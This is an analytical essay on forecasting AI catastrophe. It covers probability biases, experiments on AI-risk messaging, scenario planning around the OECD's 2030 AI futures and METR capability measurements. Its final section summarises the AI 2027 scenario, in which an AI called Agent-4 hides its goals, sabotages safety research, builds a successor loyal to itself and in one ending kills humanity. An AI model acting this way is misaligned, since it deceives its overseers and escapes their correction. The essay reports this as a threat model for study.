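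The most relevant test for AI forecasting took place in July 1982 at an international congress on forecasting in Istanbul. The 115 participants were mostly professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group gave an average probability of 0.14% that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group gave an average of 0.47%, more than three times as high, for a Russian invasion of Poland together with a complete suspension of relations. Both averages are geometric means, which limit the effect of a few very high answers. In a similar pair of questions, the average estimate was 0.22% for a 30% fall in American oil consumption and 0.36% for the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices.

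Each forecaster saw only one version, so none contradicted themselves. But the two groups cannot both have been right, because if the invasion and the suspension together had a probability of 0.47%, the suspension alone had at least that. The experiment does not show which group was wrong. The group with the short question may not have thought of Poland. If so, the longer question made the other group's estimate more accurate by reminding them of a real way the suspension could happen. Tversky and Kahneman explain the smaller effect for oil in much the same way, since anyone who thinks about a large fall in consumption will probably think of prices without being prompted.

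They also suggest a mechanism that is plainly an error. People find it more natural to ask how likely a suspension would be if the Soviet Union invaded Poland than how likely both events are. The answer to the first question is fairly high, and it raises their answer to the second. A reader of an AI scenario can make the same mistake by judging how likely the ending is given the earlier events, while paying too little attention to how likely those events are.

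Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination, establish that an outcome is feasible and set bounds on its probability, but could be highly misleading as the main tool for estimating probabilities. Besides the conjunction fallacy, they pointed to a tendency to overrate a plan's success compared with an equally probable failure. Success is one sequence of likely steps, whereas failure can come about in many ways, each of them unlikely. This tendency should make both an AI's plan to take over the world and a company's plan to prevent it look more likely to work than they are.

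### Wording, counting and replications

Critics have objected that the students may have reasoned well but understood the question differently from how the experimenters meant it. In conversation, someone who hears "Linda is a bank teller" next to "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" may take the first to mean that she is not a feminist. The students may also have taken "probable" to mean "plausible".

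Tversky and Kahneman had tried many versions of their problems, and the size of the error varied a great deal.

| Problem | Who answered | Share who made the error |
|---|---|---|
| Linda: choose the more probable statement | 142 undergraduates | 85% |
| Linda: rate the statements, with "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 undergraduates | 57% |
| Linda: choose a statement to bet on, with a hypothetical $10 prize | 60 undergraduates | 56% |
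| Linda: rate how likely each statement is | 64 graduate students who had taken statistics courses | 36% |
| Heart attacks: estimate percentages of the men in a survey | 147 undergraduates | 65% |
| Heart attacks: estimate numbers out of 100 men | 117 undergraduates | 25% |
| Heart attacks: the same, after estimating how many of the 100 are over 55 | 360 undergraduates | 11% |

Wording explains part of the result, but over half of the undergraduates still made the error when the statement explicitly covered both feminists and non-feminists. Misreading is an even weaker explanation for the physicians' errors. Tversky and Kahneman asked 62 of them how they had understood the question, and 60 said they had taken the symptom to be one among several, as intended.

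Asking for counts made a larger difference. The psychologist Ralph Hertwig argued that the error disappears when people estimate how many of 100 people fit a description, and that any remaining errors come from the ambiguity of "and", which can also join two separate groups, as in "friends and colleagues". In 2001 he and Kahneman tested these claims together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, and got mixed results.

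Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the test online with 1,032 people, each of whom answered only one version. On average, people estimated that 9.9 of 100 people like Linda are bank tellers. The average was 18.8 for "bank tellers and feminists" and 19.6 for "bank tellers and are feminists", a wording that should leave no doubt about the meaning. Both averages exceed the first by about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect by psychologists' usual standards. Changing "and" to "and are" made no detectable difference.

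The same people also read about James, a college dropout from a bohemian family who had travelled to Asia to learn crafts. They estimated that 18.4 of 100 people like James were Republicans and that 15.2 were Republicans and artists, so on average they did not commit the fallacy. The fallacy thus occurs with some stories even when the question is clearly worded and asks for counts, but not with others. Tversky and Kahneman had written their problems to produce it and said that the results did not measure how common it is. A detailed AI scenario may mislead its readers in this way, but only testing can show whether it does.

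Counting may help mainly because it draws attention to a definite group of people. *Frequency formats, probability formats, or problem structure* describes an experiment that separated the use of counts from the mention of a group to which the figures refer, which earlier studies had mixed up. When both formats named such a group, probabilities reduced errors as much as counts did. For one-off events like an AI catastrophe, there is no such group. A forecaster could instead imagine 100 ways the next decade might go and ask in how many of them an AI releases a virus, and in how many of those everyone dies. This form makes it easy to see that the second number cannot exceed the first. It is unclear whether imaginary decades help people as much as a real group does, such as the men in a health survey.

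### Listing the ways an event could happen

A story joins events with "and", whereas a list of possible causes joins them with "or". Lists change estimates too. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler set out an explanation in 1994, which they called support theory. They proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some support, meaning the strength of the evidence that a person can find for it. If s(A) is the support for one possibility and s(B) the support for its alternative, the judged probability of A is

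s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Listing the ways A could happen usually raises s(A), because it reminds people of possibilities they had forgotten and draws their attention to the others. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone asks the warehouse manager how likely a robot is to injure anyone next year. The manager finds support of 2 for an injury and 98 for no injury, which gives 2%. The safety engineer then asks how likely a robot is to injure someone by ignoring a stop order, by dropping a shelf, by catching fire or in some other way. The manager now finds support of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 for these, a total of 3, and the estimate rises to 3/101, or about 3%.

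Both questions are about the same event, so the answers should be equal. The theory does not show which is better. The 3% figure is more accurate if the manager had forgotten about battery fires, but less accurate if the list only made familiar dangers feel more numerous.

In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman ran an experiment that came close to testing how imagining an event affects judgments of its probability. Some of their 245 students estimated the probability of a flood somewhere in North America in 1983 that would drown more than 1,000 people. Their average estimate was 2.2%. The others estimated the probability of an earthquake in California causing such a flood, and their average was 3.1%. The first question already covered floods caused by earthquakes, but the students who answered it apparently gave earthquakes too little weight because nobody had mentioned them.

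People tend to give too little probability to causes that are missing from a list. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of the reasons why a car might not start, with some of the main branches removed for part of the group. Those who saw the shortened diagram should have moved all the missing probability to "all other problems", but they moved only a small part of it. People who read a list of paths to an AI catastrophe will probably also give too little weight to Kaplan and Garrick's "other". Critics of a high estimate may therefore be neglecting paths that nobody has described, though this does not show how probable those paths are.

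Listing more examples of an event does not always raise estimates of its probability. Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that unusual examples can make an event seem less likely, as when a question about deaths from disease lists only rare diseases. Someone who illustrates the danger of AI with molecular machines and secret robot factories may therefore lower the audience's estimate, whereas more ordinary examples, such as power cuts and faked phone calls, might have raised it.

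The alternative can also be spelled out as a list. An AI catastrophe might fail to happen because progress slows, because governments stop the most dangerous projects, because an early accident frightens everyone or because alignment turns out to be easy. Each item adds to s(B) and lowers the estimated probability of catastrophe. A person who hears only one of the lists will therefore tend to move towards the view of whoever wrote it.

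### Vivid descriptions

A vivid description is concrete, emotional and easy to picture. Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the experiments on vividness in 1982 and found little support for the intuitive idea that vivid messages, being easier to remember, generally influence people more than dull ones. In most of the experiments, the vivid version persuaded people no more than a dull version with the same information. This is compatible with the results on imagination, because Carroll's students had to imagine the election result themselves, whereas someone who reads a vivid article may not picture anything for long.

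Taylor and Thompson found better support for the influence of individual cases, which often move people more than statistics do. Psychologists later studied a version of this called the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to help one named person more readily than many anonymous ones. Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley combined the available studies in 2016 and found that the effect was small, with an average correlation of 0.05.

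Tabi Ward and her colleagues tested the effect with stories about AI in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*. They wrote short stories about biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. Each story had one version about an individual victim and another that gave the scale of the problem in statistics. The 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, each reported their concern before and after reading one story. Concern rose after every story, and it rose slightly more when there was an individual victim (regression coefficient 0.06). Participants also rated the stories about individual victims as more vivid, and in the researchers' analysis this accounted for the difference.

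The story that people found most compelling was about a victim of a nerve agent designed by an AI. It was the only story set in a hypothetical future, so an event can arouse concern without having happened. But Ward and her colleagues measured how concerned people were, not how probable they thought the event was, and the two can differ. A parent may worry more about a child's flight than about the drive to the airport while knowing that the drive is more dangerous.

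A personal story can also fail. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages about AI. One of the weakest was a first-person line about an AI that was a good therapist until it made its user doubt what was real. It scored low enough to pull down the average for all the messages about mental health.

### What messages about AI change

Few experiments have asked people for a probability of an AI catastrophe before and after they read an argument. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes one, which the research group calls "small and scrappy". About 570 Americans took part in four polls, 500 of them in the main one. They stated how likely it was that very advanced AI, if people develop it, would cause human extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered, then read one of eleven arguments and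 answered again.

Most people in the main poll did not change their estimates after reading the argument, while 20% raised them and 15% lowered them. The average rose by about 1.3%. In the first poll, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. AI Impacts had printed counterarguments beneath each argument in that poll, and when it removed them, the overall shift was upwards. Support theory would predict this, since the counterarguments listed ways in which catastrophe might not happen.

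One of the eleven arguments was a control, introduced like the others but containing only the claim that AI might contribute substantially to music. People rated it the third most compelling, although it was among the worst at raising estimates. People who chose from buttons with ranges also gave lower starting estimates than people who used a slider or typed a number. Since an irrelevant argument was rated so highly and the answer format made such a difference, a shift of 1.3% could easily be noise.

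The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates. It included the claim that experts put substantial probability, such as 5%, on human extinction. A reader of AI Impacts' post suggested that this figure had pulled answers down towards 5%, because participants' average estimate was 24% beforehand. If so, Hubinger's "more than 10%" may have reassured some of the people who heard it in September 2026.

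A longer and more personal presentation was followed by larger shifts. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes about why sufficiently advanced AI could cause extinction, and Kestin then questioned and challenged him for about 35 minutes before the audience joined in. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed both surveys. Their average probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this was a move of only one range among the seven that people could choose from.

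Once again, most people did not change their estimates. Of the 35 who did, 29 raised them and 6 lowered them. Estimates changed most among people who had heard little about the subject: 60% of them raised their estimates, and the group's average rose by 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. Before the event, familiarity with the subject had no significant correlation with people's estimates. Afterwards, people who were less familiar with it gave higher estimates, and they also gained the most confidence.

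Newcomers may have been right to change their estimates the most, because they had the most to learn, or they may have been the least able to notice what was missing from the argument. The survey cannot separate these explanations, because no comparison group heard an equally good speaker argue the opposite. Soares was also both the speaker and one of the researchers, and people who have just listened to someone for an hour may feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll. Above all, the audience chose to attend a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their starting estimate of about 50% was ten times the median of 5% that AI researchers had given in a 2023 survey, so it is poor evidence of what the public thinks.

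The largest experiments used rating scales instead of probabilities. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain in the first half of 2024. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks from AI, its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. Unlike the Harvard survey, the experiments assigned the readings at random, which allowed a fair comparison.

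Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in one study and by 0.25 in another. The question asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the harm, so people could give a higher rating because they thought AI could kill everyone, even if they didn't think it would. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this ambiguity and added separate questions about likelihood within ten years and about impact. People rated existential risks as less likely than immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, whichever headlines they had read.

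Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from those immediate harms, and they found no consistent sign that it does. In one study the headlines seemed to lower the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but the effect narrowly missed significance after correction for the many tests, and it did not recur in the next study. Participants read only a few headlines in one sitting, so the experiments do not show what months of coverage, like that of autumn 2026, would do.

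Willingness to act is a separate matter. Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to find messages that would lead people to sign a petition or contact a representative. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they asked 1,063 Americans 15 questions, each asking them to pick the most and least compelling of four messages from a set of 18. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk came last.

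This method only ranks messages, so it does not show whether the messages about extinction had no effect or just a smaller effect than the others. Participants also did not have to sign anything. Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result partly by saying that people avoid reminders of death and partly by saying that they have nothing in their own lives to compare with an AI takeover. Neither explanation requires people to think extinction improbable. Someone may believe there is a 10% chance of it and still find a message about their daughter's chatbot more compelling. The test also took place eleven months before Coxon's resignation, when, as Trippenbach and colleagues noted, hardly anyone was yet searching the internet for "AI extinction".

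### Correcting an estimate

These experiments don't justify dismissing a high p(doom) as the product of films and frightening posts. They compare people's estimates with other people's, or with their own earlier ones, and hardly ever with what happened. They can show that a story moved an estimate by some amount without good reason. The appropriate correction is to subtract that amount, which returns the estimate to where it was before the story, not to zero. For the participants in AI Impacts' main poll, that would be a correction of about 1.3% to an average that was already far higher.

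The earlier estimate may also be biased, upwards by decades of films and downwards by the difficulty of picturing the end of humanity. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to correct for it. A reader can write down a probability for the plain outcome before reading a scenario, then check whether the scenario contained anything new. A higher estimate is reasonable if the scenario shows a route to disaster that the reader had overlooked and that holds up when a specialist examines it, but the first estimate should stand if the scenario only adds names, dates and a convincing motive. The same test applies to a reassuring scenario in which every safeguard works.

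Carroll's students who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than their classmates did, without good reason, and Carter won. The forecasters in Istanbul who read about an invasion of Poland also gave a higher estimate than their colleagues, but in 1983 the Soviet Union neither invaded Poland nor broke off relations with the United States. The same kind of bias affected both groups' estimates, while the outcomes depended on American voters and on the two governments.

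## Scenario planning and the OECD's four AI futures for 2030

The forecasters in Istanbul each had to assign a number to an event. Scenario planners usually decline to do this. Governments now use scenario planning for AI, and in February 2026 the OECD published four scenarios for how capable AI might be by 2030. A year of measurements is already available to compare them with.

The method grew out of Herman Kahn's work on nuclear war at RAND in the 1950s. Kahn wanted officials to consider how such a war might start, how many people might die and how the survivors might rebuild, because he thought those who refused would prepare badly. His approach later intrigued planners at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, including Pierre Wack, an economist at its French company. Wack led Shell's scenario work for the next decade.

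*Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) describes the first trial, in France. Nobody knew how much natural gas would be available to compete with oil, or whether the French government would open up an oil market that favoured national companies. Large or small gas supplies, combined with an open or a protected market, gave four scenarios. Planners still use this two-by-two grid, but Wack was disappointed with it. The four scenarios suggested obvious but conflicting strategies, and managers had no way to choose between them. In 1971 his team wrote four scenarios for the whole company, but Shell's directors could not act on those either.

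These directors were used to uncertainty and often had to decide whether to risk $50 million on exploring for oil. But geological theory and similar sites guided their drilling decisions, whereas the scenarios only listed things that might happen. Wack's team therefore studied what the oil-producing countries wanted. The team expected Iran's reserves to grow for five years and then shrink, after which Iran would gain more from raising prices than from pumping more oil. This gave the team a strong reason to expect a price rise, rather than treat it as one of several possibilities.

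Wack called such things predetermined elements, meaning events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have yet to unfold. Someone who knows that heavy rain has fallen on the upper Ganges, for example, can predict that something extraordinary will happen about a week later at Benares, far downstream.

### What Shell foresaw

In October 1973 Arab producers cut oil supplies, and within months the price had roughly quadrupled. According to strategy+business, scenario planning alerted Shell's directors in advance to this crisis, the price shock of 1979, the collapse of the oil market in 1986 and the fall of the Soviet Union. Shell reportedly rose from seventh to second place among the large oil companies.

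Wack's own account supports a more modest claim. Shell's planners foresaw that power would pass from buyers to sellers and that the Gulf states would probably limit production. But they had already reached the main conclusion in a study of the year 2000 and confirmed it in a 15-year planning exercise, and these findings led Shell to try scenario planning in 1971. In one of the 1971 scenarios, producing governments tripled their income per barrel, but only after negotiations due in 1975. Shell did not recommend the method to all its businesses until 1973, which left little time for it to affect refineries and tankers that take years to build.

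Futures Garden's *Scenario Planning* notes that scholars dispute whether the scenarios caused Shell's rise. There is no way to test how Shell would have done with the same analysis presented as an ordinary forecast. Wack is also the main source on the value of his own work, and companies whose scenarios missed a crisis have less reason to write about them. His best-supported claim, and the least flattering, is that directors took no action on the first scenarios they saw.

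### From a decision to a test

A planning exercise should start from a decision, because the decision determines which uncertainties matter. Suppose an education ministry has to decide whether to double the places on its four-year programming degrees, starting in 2027. The first of the additional students would look for work in 2031.

The planners list the driving forces that could change how many programmers the country needs, such as the abilities of AI systems, their price, the birth rate and the law on liability for faulty software. They then set aside the predetermined elements. Changes in the birth rate, for example, cannot affect this decision because everyone who will be old enough to start a degree in 2030 is already alive. The planners rank the remaining forces by how much they matter and how uncertain they are, and those that score high on both are the critical uncertainties.

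Even a short list of uncertainties can produce too many combinations to examine one by one. Ten uncertainties with five possible values each give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations, and a planner who spent one minute on each would need more than 18 years of nonstop work.

The usual remedy is to keep two uncertainties, give each two values, and use them as the axes of a grid. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026), for example, uses progress in AI and the development of workers' skills. The ministry might ask whether AI can complete a month-long software project alone, and whether the law requires a qualified person to approve the result. The other eight uncertainties then have to stay fixed or follow from these two, so the choice of axes largely determines what the planners can discover. It also helps if the axes are independent. If parliament would only require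 human approval once AI had become very capable, the combination of less capable AI and required approval would be very unlikely.

Planners who want to keep all ten uncertainties can use morphological analysis, which rules out pairs of values that cannot occur together. Ten uncertainties form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, so this takes 1,125 judgements, which is tedious but possible. Each combination ruled out removes up to 5⁸ = 390,625 complete futures, or 4% of the original total. The method's weakness is that wrongly ruling out a combination also removes hundreds of thousands of futures from further consideration.

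The planners write a narrative for each future they keep, explaining how the world got there from the present. They also choose warning signs, which are observations that would differ between futures, such as the number of job advertisements for junior programmers. Finally, they test the plan in every future. Doubling the degree places works well if people have to approve all software and badly if AI does the work unchecked. A degree that lets students change subject after two years might do tolerably well in all four futures, so the ministry could choose it without knowing which future is coming.

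### The OECD's four futures

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four scenarios by a single factor, whether progress in the most advanced AI systems stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It draws on published research, interviews with nine specialists, and extrapolations of the length of tasks AI systems can complete, using information available up to October 2025. Each scenario also has scores on nine OECD scales of ability, such as language, creativity and physical manipulation. A score of 5 is roughly human level, and the OECD gave the best systems of late 2024 scores of 2 or 3.

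| | Progress stalls | Progress slows | Progress continues | Progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed growth in task length | Doubles once more, then stops | Each doubling takes 30% longer | Doubles every 7 months | Each doubling is 10% faster |
| Software task that AI completes half the time, mid-2030 | 4 hours | 2 days | 24 days | Over a month |
| Language score | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Problem-solving score | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
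| Robotic intelligence score | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Historical comparison | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 | Antibiotic discovery after its "golden era" | Moore's law for computer chips | Falling cost of DNA sequencing |

Like the ministry, the OECD had too many combinations to consider. Nine scales with five levels each allow 5⁹ = 1,953,125 ability profiles. Hobbs and colleagues reduced these to four scenarios by assuming that abilities keep improving at roughly their current rates relative to one another. They added two variants of each scenario in which this assumption fails. In "Forgetful AI", for example, progress continues but systems still cannot retain much of what they learn on the job. In "Digital-Only AI", robots fall further behind.

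Hobbs and colleagues list evidence for and against each scenario. Progress could stall if training models to reason helps with mathematics and code but little else. But a stall would also require researchers to stop finding improvements like those that, between 2012 and 2023, halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Progress could continue because companies can probably keep enlarging their training runs until 2030, reaching 10,000 times the computing power used for GPT-4. Such a run might draw 6 gigawatts of electricity, compared with about 20 for all the data centres in the United States.

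The case for acceleration rests partly on AI helping to build better AI, but the OECD cites conflicting trials on this point. In one set, developers with coding assistants completed tasks at a 26% higher rate. In another, experienced developers worked about 20% more slowly with AI, though they believed it had sped them up.

The 10% in the accelerating scenario is, as Hobbs and colleagues admit, relatively arbitrary. If each doubling were 30% faster than the last, the scenario would arrive in 2027, and if it were 3% faster, in 2034. The assumption also behaves strangely over longer periods. If the first doubling takes 7 months and each later one takes 10% less time, the total time for infinitely many doublings is

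7 + 6.3 + 5.67 + … = 7 / 0.1 = 70 months

AI systems would therefore be able to complete tasks of any length within six years, but this result comes from the formula rather than from evidence about AI. Hobbs and colleagues avoid the problem by stopping their extrapolations at one-month tasks, because they think task length no longer measures ability well beyond that point.

The nine specialists included Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, who have both warned about the dangers of AI, and the robotics researcher Hiroshi Ishiguro. The abilities they expected AI to have by 2030 matched the slowing and continuing scenarios, but all of them considered a wide range of outcomes plausible, and some doubted that AI would match people even over several decades. Hobbs and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence to rule out any scenario, and assigned no probabilities.

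According to the OECD's web page *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, its report contributed "empirical foresight" to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Influence also ran the other way, since Bengio, who chaired the safety report, was one of the OECD's nine interviewees, and members of the safety report's writing team advised Hobbs and colleagues. The same range of futures appearing in both reports would therefore count as roughly one opinion.

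Wack would probably have called the OECD's scenarios first-generation. He used the term for scenarios that put numbers on an obvious uncertainty, for example by assuming an oil price of $20 or $40, and he thought they helped people to understand a situation but not to act. The OECD's report is for governments in general, so its scenarios don't test a particular decision. They also include little about who would control the systems or what people would do with them, so a ministry would have to add all of this itself.

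The British government's science office, GO-Science, has gone further in that direction. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios* describes five futures, called Slow Burn, Open Frontier, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and has a chapter on how to use them. The page that introduces them, *AI Scenarios 2030*, describes them as tools for stress-testing policy and as a shared baseline for the whole government. A shared baseline makes departments' plans easier to compare, but if it omits something important, every department's plans will omit it too.

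### A year of measurements

The task lengths in the OECD's scenarios come from METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI systems. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure, called a time horizon. They timed people with relevant expertise on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and had AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The fitted curve has the form

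P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon and k describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, h was 137 minutes. The model succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of 26 minutes, which makes k about 0.83, so it should have succeeded on about 24% of tasks that take a person nine hours. A time horizon doesn't show how long a model can keep running, and a model may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

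In one passage, the OECD gives GPT-5's time horizon as 217 minutes, probably because someone misread 2 hours 17 minutes, but the extrapolations use the correct 137. The OECD's "days" are 24 hours long (it counts a month as 43,830 minutes), so the 24 days in the continuing scenario are 576 hours of human work, or more than 14 weeks at 40 hours a week. The scenario's narrative describes tasks that take a person roughly a month, or about 170 working hours. A reader could easily take the two descriptions as equivalent, although the first is more than three times as long.

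METR (2026) reported in January that time horizons had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, the rate the OECD used. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours. Time horizons grow by a factor of 3.3 a year at the earlier rate and by a factor of ten at the later one.

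For fifteen months after GPT-5, the OECD's assumptions give a time horizon of 4.6 hours if progress stalls, about 8 if it slows, 10 if it continues and 11 if it accelerates. The measured time horizon is 27 hours, more than twice the highest of these. If the new rate lasts, in about three months the best public models will reach the level that the slowing scenario gives for mid-2030, and in the spring of 2028 they will reach the continuing scenario's level for the same date.

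The stalled scenario, in which AI systems are still limited to four-hour tasks in 2030, is therefore already wrong about software tasks. Progress could still stall, but at a much higher level. Hobbs and colleagues allow for this when they note that AI might advance rapidly until 2027 and then plateau. A ministry using their scenarios in December 2026 should keep the four rates of progress but start them all from the current level of AI capability.

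These measurements are imprecise because models now complete so many of the available tasks that few hard ones remain to show where they fail. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes a model whose time horizon could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. The 27-hour figure also comes from newer and harder tasks than GPT-5's 137-minute figure, so the comparison over fifteen months is approximate.

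AI agents' time horizons appear shorter on ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. On that evidence, their time horizon for research at OpenAI is under four hours, shorter than in the OECD's stalled scenario. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do, because a task that a computer can mark has to be tidier than most real work.

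Naam is probably right about the level, but the same data are poor evidence that progress has stalled. The success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, from 23% in March. It varied widely by task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Figures like these are better for a planner who needs to know what AI can do in a particular office, while METR's tasks are better for following the trend because they change less from year to year.

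There is also evidence about AI's contribution to its own development, which the OECD gave as the cause of acceleration. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI), METR's best guess was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

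None of this establishes that the accelerating scenario as a whole is coming true, because in that scenario AI also matches people in creativity and social interaction, and robots handle complex tasks in many industries. Progress in one ability is weak evidence of progress in the others. When Hobbs and colleagues wrote, the length of science problems that AI could solve was doubling every 2.5 months, while the time a car could drive itself without help was doubling every 20 months.

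### Leaving out the probabilities

Wack argues for leaving out probabilities because forecasts fail when managers most need them. Forecasters usually assume that tomorrow will resemble today, which is often right until something important changes. In the summer of 1981, the median prediction of five prominent forecasters was that the American economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%. A company that had prepared for three different versions of 1982 would have had a plan ready. Planners also worry that if they call one future 60% likely, everyone will stop preparing for the others.

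Another reason the OECD avoided percentages was that its specialists had little confidence in their own predictions. Percentages would have given the false precision that VipulNaik warned about. AI 2027 accepts that risk in order to give readers one detailed, dated future that they can check.

But readers who get no probabilities tend to supply their own. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen showed in 2005 that people dividing probability among the items on a list lean towards giving each an equal share. An equal split would give accelerating progress 25% because the OECD wrote four scenarios, and Take-Off 20% because GO-Science wrote five. The OECD's specialists did not think the four futures equally likely, since their expectations matched the middle two, but this appears in a short chapter after all the scenarios, so someone who reads only the summary could miss it.

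A set of scenarios can also be too narrow. In 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring, the tendency to start from an available figure and adjust it too little. All four of the OECD's extrapolations start from the same 137 minutes and adjust the same seven-month trend, and after fifteen months the measured value was outside the range of all four. Hobbs and colleagues warned that their scenarios did not cover every plausible future, and one surprise does not prove that anchoring was the cause. Still, planners could guard against anchoring by having somebody write at least one future without looking at the trend.

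Wack always included a "surprise-free" scenario close to what managers already expected, although in his experience such futures rarely came to pass. He feared that managers would otherwise find the whole set of scenarios alien and reject it. He may well have been right, but a surprise-free scenario also gives managers a respectable reason to keep the plan they already had.

Leaving out probabilities does not remove the need to judge them. In the warehouse, the planners budgeted for a second person on the night shift because one supervisor could not cope in the future with robots from rival makers. Suppose that this person costs €40,000 a year and would prevent losses of €400,000 a year in that future, and none in the other two. Hiring is then worthwhile on average if the probability of that future is above

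40,000 / 400,000 = 10%

Planners who hire the second person are acting as if the probability is above 10%, whether or not they say so. They need only judge whether it is above or below 10%, and writing that judgment down would let colleagues dispute it. If the threshold were 0.1% or 90%, most people could agree on the decision without any forecast. When the threshold falls within the range that specialists argue about, leaving out the probability hides their disagreement without resolving it.

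Experiments give scenario planning some support. Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf reported in 2013 that management students who went through the full process were less swayed by how a problem was worded and made better decisions by the researchers' measure. Shardul Phadnis and colleagues reported in 2015 that field experts' opinion of a long-range investment rose or fell according to how it performed in the scenario they had just used. After several scenarios, more of the experts preferred flexible investments.

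Planners hope for flexibility, but the experts' shifts in opinion resemble those of Carroll's students, who thought a victory more likely after imagining it. Using several scenarios may help mainly because each one counteracts the others. If so, the choice of scenarios matters a great deal. Neither study checked whether the decisions turned out well, although the organisers of one forecasting tournament trained some entrants in scenario methods and scored their predictions.

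## AI 2027 and how its predictions have fared

*AI 2027* is a scenario forecast that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It follows a single rate of progress month by month, with figures for revenue, computing power and test scores, whereas the OECD allowed for four rates. The project is a small nonprofit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee. Kokotajlo wrote the content with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it to be more engaging. According to Rodriguez and Cox, millions of people have read it, including the American vice-president, JD Vance.

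### One path, two endings

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. During 2026 OpenBrain's AI agents become so good at programming that its algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI help. China starts to merge its AI companies' research, and early in 2027 its spies steal OpenBrain's best model. By March 2027 OpenBrain has a superhuman coder, an AI that does the job of the best human coder in AI research, but faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies. These copies help build better AI, which helps build even better AI, and by December the company has a superintelligence.

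By the autumn, however, the newest model, Agent-4, has goals of its own and is sabotaging the safety research that might reveal them. The safety team has several warning signs but no proof. After someone leaks the team's memo to the New York Times, a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4 while DeepCent is only two months behind.

In the race ending, OpenBrain continues the work. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to Agent-4, AI systems take over the economy and build robots that build more robots, and in 2030, when they no longer need people, they kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to reassess. Outside researchers catch Agent-4 in contradictory lies, shut it down and go back to a weaker model that has to reason in readable English. OpenBrain still builds a superintelligence by April 2028,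 but this one obeys the small group of executives and officials who control it.

The team wrote the race ending first because it seemed the most plausible continuation. In episode *50* of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026), Lifland said they added the slowdown ending partly to work out what success would look like and partly because a single ending might make them seem more confident than they were. They also tried to write a more robust happy ending, in which the world takes as long as it needs to make AI safe, but could not make the international politics believable. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, Max Harms called the race ending the only realistic path and complained of "wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown ending. Lifland largely concedes this, since the people in that ending have only a few months to test their fix and are lucky that it works.

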